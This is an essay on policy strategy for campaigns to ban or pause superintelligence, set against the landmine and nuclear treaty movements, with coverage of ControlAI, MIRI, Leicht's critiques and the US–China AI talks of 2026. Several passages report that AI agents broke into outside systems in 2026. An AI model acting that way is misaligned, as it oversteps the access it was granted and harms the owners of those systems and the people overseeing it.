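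Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI than landmines are, because a war between two countries outside the ban treaty could harm people everywhere. The ban treaty's record is therefore more worrying for AI treaty advocates than the landmine campaign's is encouraging. The freeze movement at least tried to stop the two countries making most of the weapons. The Sanders–Casar bill and MIRI's plan for an American–Chinese agreement resemble that movement more than the Ottawa process.

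Economic interests make a halt to superintelligence development harder to win than a ban on landmines. A simple mine costs a few dollars, and no country's economy depends on making them. A government that gave up superintelligence might believe it was losing medical discoveries and economic growth as well as a weapon. Autonomous weapons are a closer comparison, because the countries that have them value them and have resisted binding rules.

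But this difference depends partly on whether leaders believe the warnings. If Des Browne is right that nobody could control superintelligence, then nobody could profit from it for long. Warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic may make a halt easier to discuss, though neither asked the Security Council for one.

Landmine campaigners could also bring survivors to meet the delegates, and opponents of nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but superintelligence has no victims yet. The nuclear freeze movement suggests that people will march against a disaster that hasn't happened, although its marchers already knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city.

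The shortage of time may be the most serious difference. The Ottawa process was exceptionally fast, but it still took about 29 months from Axworthy's invitation until the treaty was in force. Even if an AI treaty moved as quickly, better algorithms could make a cap on training outdated before it took effect.

The earlier campaigners also had time to fail and try again. Opponents of nuclear weapons spent about a decade on the model convention before they settled on a different kind of treaty, and no nuclear war broke out in the meantime. Treaty advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years may not get a second attempt. The landmine negotiators wrote their text in under a year, so governments can move quickly when they want to. But mines worked much the same way in 1999 as in 1996, so a definition from the start of the talks still fitted the weapon at the end.

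## The dispute over whether these campaigns have leverage

The campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons won treaties but mostly failed to bind the strongest military powers. AI treaty advocates face a similar charge, that they have retreated to places where politicians will listen but can't decide how AI develops.

The charge that these campaigns lack leverage has three premises: only the United States and China can stop frontier development, the venues the advocates chose have little influence on either country, and the same money and people could do more elsewhere. Few critics defend all three. Some also fear that the campaigns will provoke a backlash and make good AI policy harder to pass.

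### Can anyone else stop frontier AI?

Rufo Guerreschi wants a treaty, but he is the bluntest about how little other countries matter. He writes that "it is all in the hands of two men", meaning Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. His coalition is trying to reach the people around Trump.

Advocates can reply that Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off the supply of advanced chips, but both depend on American technology or protection, so neither could defy Washington for long. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote instead that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an agreement. Miotti conceded there was "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation", but said that people had once been just as doubtful about nuclear non-proliferation.

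That precedent shows attitudes can change, but non-proliferation let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their own weapons, whereas a halt would require the leading powers to give something up.

The critics are mostly right about who can stop frontier AI, which makes ControlAI's choice of countries look odd. Based on figures from lgonza and ControlAI, only about a fifth of the group's work briefing lawmakers in spring 2026 took place in the United States, and none is known to have taken place in China.

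### Do lawmakers influence a deal between presidents?

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described a leader who negotiates with another country as playing two games at once, one against the foreign leader and one at home, with the legislators, officials, companies and voters whose consent the deal needs. He used the term "win-set" for the agreements that people at home would accept. Two countries can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

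An American–Chinese agreement could range from warning each other about AI incidents, to sharing test methods, to capping training runs with inspections, to a complete halt. If the Senate would accept warnings and shared tests but not inspections, the presidents couldn't get a treaty with inspections even if both wanted one, because thirty-four senators are enough to block it. A campaign that changed enough senators' minds would make a stricter treaty possible, even though senators don't negotiate with Beijing.

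Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Both governments had resisted, but each included a faction that already wanted the policy for its own reasons, and foreign pressure helped that faction win. Treaty advocates could hope to build such a faction in Washington.

But the leader also has a veto in Putnam's model, so a willing Senate makes no difference if the president doesn't want the deal. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For now the president is a bigger obstacle than the Senate, which has no treaty to vote on yet. Winning over senators would matter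 more under a president who wanted a treaty, but the next president takes office in January 2029, which may be too late for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

Under this model, the campaigns in London and Ottawa have less leverage. British and Canadian lawmakers limit what their own governments can accept, but they have no part in a deal between Trump and Xi. The campaigns could still have an indirect effect, since Putnam noted that opinion abroad sometimes changes minds at home. There is little sign of this so far. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar defended their bill by citing the AI companies' unkept promises and the summer's break-ins, and neither argument came from the British Parliament.

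Xi mostly needs the consent of people inside the Communist Party, and the lawmaker campaigns don't seem to have reached them. Several senior Chinese scientists signed the red-lines call, so that campaign has at least some link to the Chinese debate.

### Could the money do more elsewhere?

Guerreschi would spend the money on direct diplomacy, but his coalition can't use much. It wants between $150,000 and $400,000 for 2026 and 2027. ControlAI's leaders have described what they could do with $50 million a year, 125 times the upper figure. A donor with that much could pay for all of Guerreschi's work and still have nearly everything left to spend on persuading lawmakers. His harder problem is getting access to Trump's circle.

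Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI policy, prefers narrower regulation. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to his essay "Press Play To Continue", summarises his plan as transparency rules, then audits by outside firms, then "surgical policy interventions" for any remaining dangers. The reply asks what a government should do if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous and only a global pause would help. It says supporters of milder policies never seem to answer this.

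The complaint is fair, but it is most persuasive to people who already expect the audits to find such a danger. Leicht's approach also has a better record with governments. By December 2026 the Trump administration had told frontier developers to hire outside auditors, while no government had accepted a halt. The reply to Leicht anticipates this objection and says what matters is whether a policy solves the problem, not whether it becomes law, but a policy has to do both.

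Others would put technical research first. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the focus on technical alignment was one of the really good things about the AI safety movement. Miotti responds that even if a scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it.

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that both sides can use. Pachocki believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. If he is right, technical work is badly behind, which is a reason both to fund more of it and to slow down.

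Nobody seems to have properly compared these uses of money. lgonza's favourable assessment of ControlAI compares it only with other British campaigns, and doesn't estimate what the same money would achieve in a research lab or in lobbying for audits. People are also harder to reassign than money, because someone who is good at briefing MPs may be no use at alignment research.

### The fear of a backlash

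Leicht's more serious objection is that a popular movement could damage the cause. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argues that a mass movement needs a simple demand it can keep for years, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. If a movement had settled on a pause at GPT-4's level, or on a training threshold around 10^25 FLOP, its demand would already have been unworkable.

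Leicht also thinks such a movement would struggle to tell whether it was winning. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. He therefore expects more popular causes, such as hostility to big companies or worry about the environment, to take over the movement.

Leicht also worries that building a movement with donor money could undermine the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposal to stop states from passing AI laws, and he thinks this happened because the public opposition looked genuine. If funders are seen to be building a movement, officials can dismiss sincere voters as astroturf, or paid support posing as grassroots. He notes that radical protesters can help moderates, but only while people can tell the two apart, and in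 AI safety they often share funders. Leicht later told a reader that he objected to incubating a movement strategically, not to democratic engagement.

Some of this has come true. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause training above 10^25 FLOP, a type of threshold Leicht had called outdated a year earlier. Sanders also ties superintelligence to jobs and "AI oligarchs".

Evidence of damage to moderate policy is harder to find, since Congress's proposals for regulation became stricter after the ban appeared. Fewer Republicans sponsored them, which fits Leicht's account, but the stricter terms could explain the drop without any backlash.

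His argument also fits PauseAI better than ControlAI or MIRI, because a lobbyist who openly asks for a meeting isn't posing as the grassroots. The argument applies more to ControlAI when it gives the 200,000 or more people on its mailing list tools for writing to politicians, because an MP can't easily tell which of them would have written anyway.

Other writers think the movement is too small. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that almost no major AI safety organisation has tried activism or coalition-building, and reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, towns fighting data centres and researchers who study the singularity.

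Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack that AI safety groups condemned but some other opponents of AI celebrated. It suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could direct people's anger into political action. The article treats the attack as a reason to build a better movement, though Leicht would probably see it as a reason to stay away from movements.

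In the exchange over "Press Play To Continue", Leicht also warned that the campaign might half succeed. An angry public could win an American pause that leaves out China and doesn't limit what companies do internally. He expects that investors would then flee and other groups would look for new routes to advanced AI, perhaps in places where the United States no longer leads and control of the chip supply matters less. The reply predicts that national security officials would oppose a one-sided pause and that the president would veto it or seek an international one. Leicht calls that prediction far too specific, because the officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular pause but not strong enough to kill it.

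Half of this fear applies to the Sanders–Casar bill, which wouldn't wait for China but would ban building superintelligence as well as selling it. An earlier Sanders bill for a moratorium on data centres would also have banned exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections. Congress could still produce the half-measure Leicht describes if it passed the pause and dropped the rest.

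### Waiting for a crisis

Treaty advocates can accept much of this criticism and still say they are preparing for a better moment. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how American health and transport policies reached the government's agenda, offers a theory that supports this defence. In Kingdon's account, officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and the public mood change the politics, mostly independently of one another. Sometimes a crisis or a change of government opens a policy window, when someone can attach a proposal to a problem that officials suddenly care about.

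Policy windows close quickly, so a proposal that is ready has a great advantage. It also has to look workable and fit the values of the people who decide. Advocates may spend years getting those people used to an idea, which Kingdon called softening up. ControlAI's briefings are an example. MIRI wrote its draft agreement so that leaders would have a text when they wanted one.

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said a July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

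Some prepared ideas succeeded while the window was open, including outside audits and incident alerts. But British ministers rejected the ban in Alex Sobel's bill even while they were still dealing with the break-ins. ControlAI's preparation got the ban into Parliament quickly but didn't make it acceptable to the government.

An advocate could answer that this was a fairly small crisis and that a worse one would create a bigger political opportunity. But a strategy that depends on disasters is poorly suited to a danger that might leave nobody to respond. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

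### Before and after the break-ins

If the break-ins explain most of the campaigns' results, the case that they have leverage is weak. Sorting the results by date is a rough way to check.

| Venue | Before July 2026 | July to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 125 signatures, two Lords debates, the kill-switch amendment | Sobel's bill, a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, the prime minister's four principles |
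| Canada | More than 100 lawmakers briefed, over 30 supporters of a ban | No known government action towards a ban |
| United States | More than 50,000 signatures, briefings for over 90 congressional offices | The Sanders–Casar bill, three stronger proposals for regulation |
| United Nations | The red-lines call and its workshops | The Security Council meeting, a declaration by 22 governments |
| Draft treaties | MIRI's text and several others | No known government sponsor |

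The break-ins can't explain anything that happened before July. The campaigners deserve most of the credit for the signatures and the Lords debates, though they had some help from earlier news, such as Washington's alarm in April over Anthropic's Mythos model.

The earlier results were mostly actions by individuals whom campaigners had persuaded, such as signing a statement or asking a minister a question. Governments and party leaders did more after July, but the break-ins seem to explain this better than the campaigns do, because governments also reacted where the campaigns had done little. France convened the Security Council while ControlAI was still only planning to expand to France. Finland and Norway led the declaration by 22 governments, and ControlAI isn't known to have campaigned in either country. The Bundestag scheduled a debate on powerful AI, although ControlAI's German page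 had listed only one supporter in April.

The demand for a ban follows a different pattern. In October Breese noted proposals for laws specifically on superintelligence in Britain, the EU and the United States, and campaigners had been at work in all three. The French, Finnish and Norwegian governments asked for human control or common rules. Sobel had also begun work before the break-ins, using much the same definition of superintelligence in the March amendment. The break-ins probably made politicians want to act, and the campaigns probably led some of them to ask for a ban. But the evidence comes from only a few places, and the campaigners may have chosen countries where politicians were already receptive.

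ControlAI's British total had hardly grown by August, after the July break-in had become public. ControlAI may have been slow to update its website, but alarming news alone doesn't seem to have persuaded many more lawmakers to sign, which makes it hard to credit the break-ins with all of the campaign's progress.

Another possible explanation is an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The New York Times described the essay as a call for a global slowdown, in a report quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). A minister would find this harder to dismiss from Amodei than from a campaigner, because his company would lose money.

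The essay can't explain the campaigns' earlier steps, which came before it was published. Sanders and Casar published their summary on 3 September, Sobel introduced his bill on the 8th, and the British lawmakers sent their letter on the 11th. The essay may have contributed to later events, such as Elizabeth Warren's support for a pause four days after it appeared.

Amodei also doesn't seem to have been following the campaigners. He says he became convinced over "the last few months", and the first reason he gives is how fast AI had advanced since the summer. He had already complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions moved too slowly for the technology.

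By the end of July, OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier," which asks the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief counted more than 1,100 signatories from frontier labs, including Amodei. Critics pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Breese credits an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention.

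By August, the host of ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* thought AI felt far more prominent than six months earlier, and mentioned protests against data centres and "models on the loose". Because so many causes were at work in the same few months, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to that change.

### Trump and Xi on AI

A meeting between the American and Chinese presidents is the venue with the most direct power over frontier AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

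On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. That week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

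The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI, so this doesn't show that the talks are what treaty advocates want. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Xi agreed to the name too, but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

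The two governments planned another exchange for November, which Bessent expected to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. It isn't clear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

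In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The agreement goes further than the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither country has announced a way to check compliance.

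Xi also wanted the two countries to coordinate on security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The talks show that the two rivals can agree on something about AI, as any treaty would require. But the talks have produced no limit on training, and both sides are still competing. Three days before Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

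Leaving export controls out of the September proposal probably made it easier to accept, but it also kept the talks away from chips, which a halt would depend on most.

No published account credits a campaign with any of this. Sanders had asked Trump to use the September meeting to negotiate a treaty, but the meeting produced an alert channel. Bessent proposed the channel two months after the July break-in, and the break-in is a more obvious reason for it than the campaigns. Trump's domestic incentives also favored other subjects, which are easier than AI for a president who wants a quick success from these meetings. After the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that a deal on farm exports could help Trump politically, especially in agricultural states.

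### Evidence that would help to settle the dispute

The next year should provide better evidence than the last one did.

| Event | Would favour the campaigns | Would favour their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi in Miami, December 2026 | A promise to negotiate limits on training | More alerts and trade deals, with chips still off the table |
| New Congress, January 2027 | Republican sponsors for a ban or a treaty | The same two sponsors, or no new bill |
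| Britain's G20 presidency, 2027 | A proposed code that limits development | A code about testing and openness only |
| Bills to regulate AI | Supporters who say that the campaigns persuaded them | Sponsors who leave because they don't want a link with the ban |
| Next serious AI incident | Lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed push harder than their colleagues | No difference between them |

A promise by Trump and Xi in Miami would matter most for the world, but it would be weak evidence that the campaigns have leverage, because the two leaders could have many reasons for making it. It would support the advocates' case only if officials said that lawmakers or a published draft had influenced them.

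Comparing lawmakers would be more informative, and researchers could start with the break-ins of 2026. ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, and parliaments publish speeches and votes. Lawmakers who agreed to a briefing may have been more worried about AI from the start, so comparing them with all other lawmakers could overstate ControlAI's influence. If ControlAI released the briefing dates, researchers could make a fairer comparison between lawmakers who were briefed before July and those who had accepted a briefing but were still waiting when the news broke.
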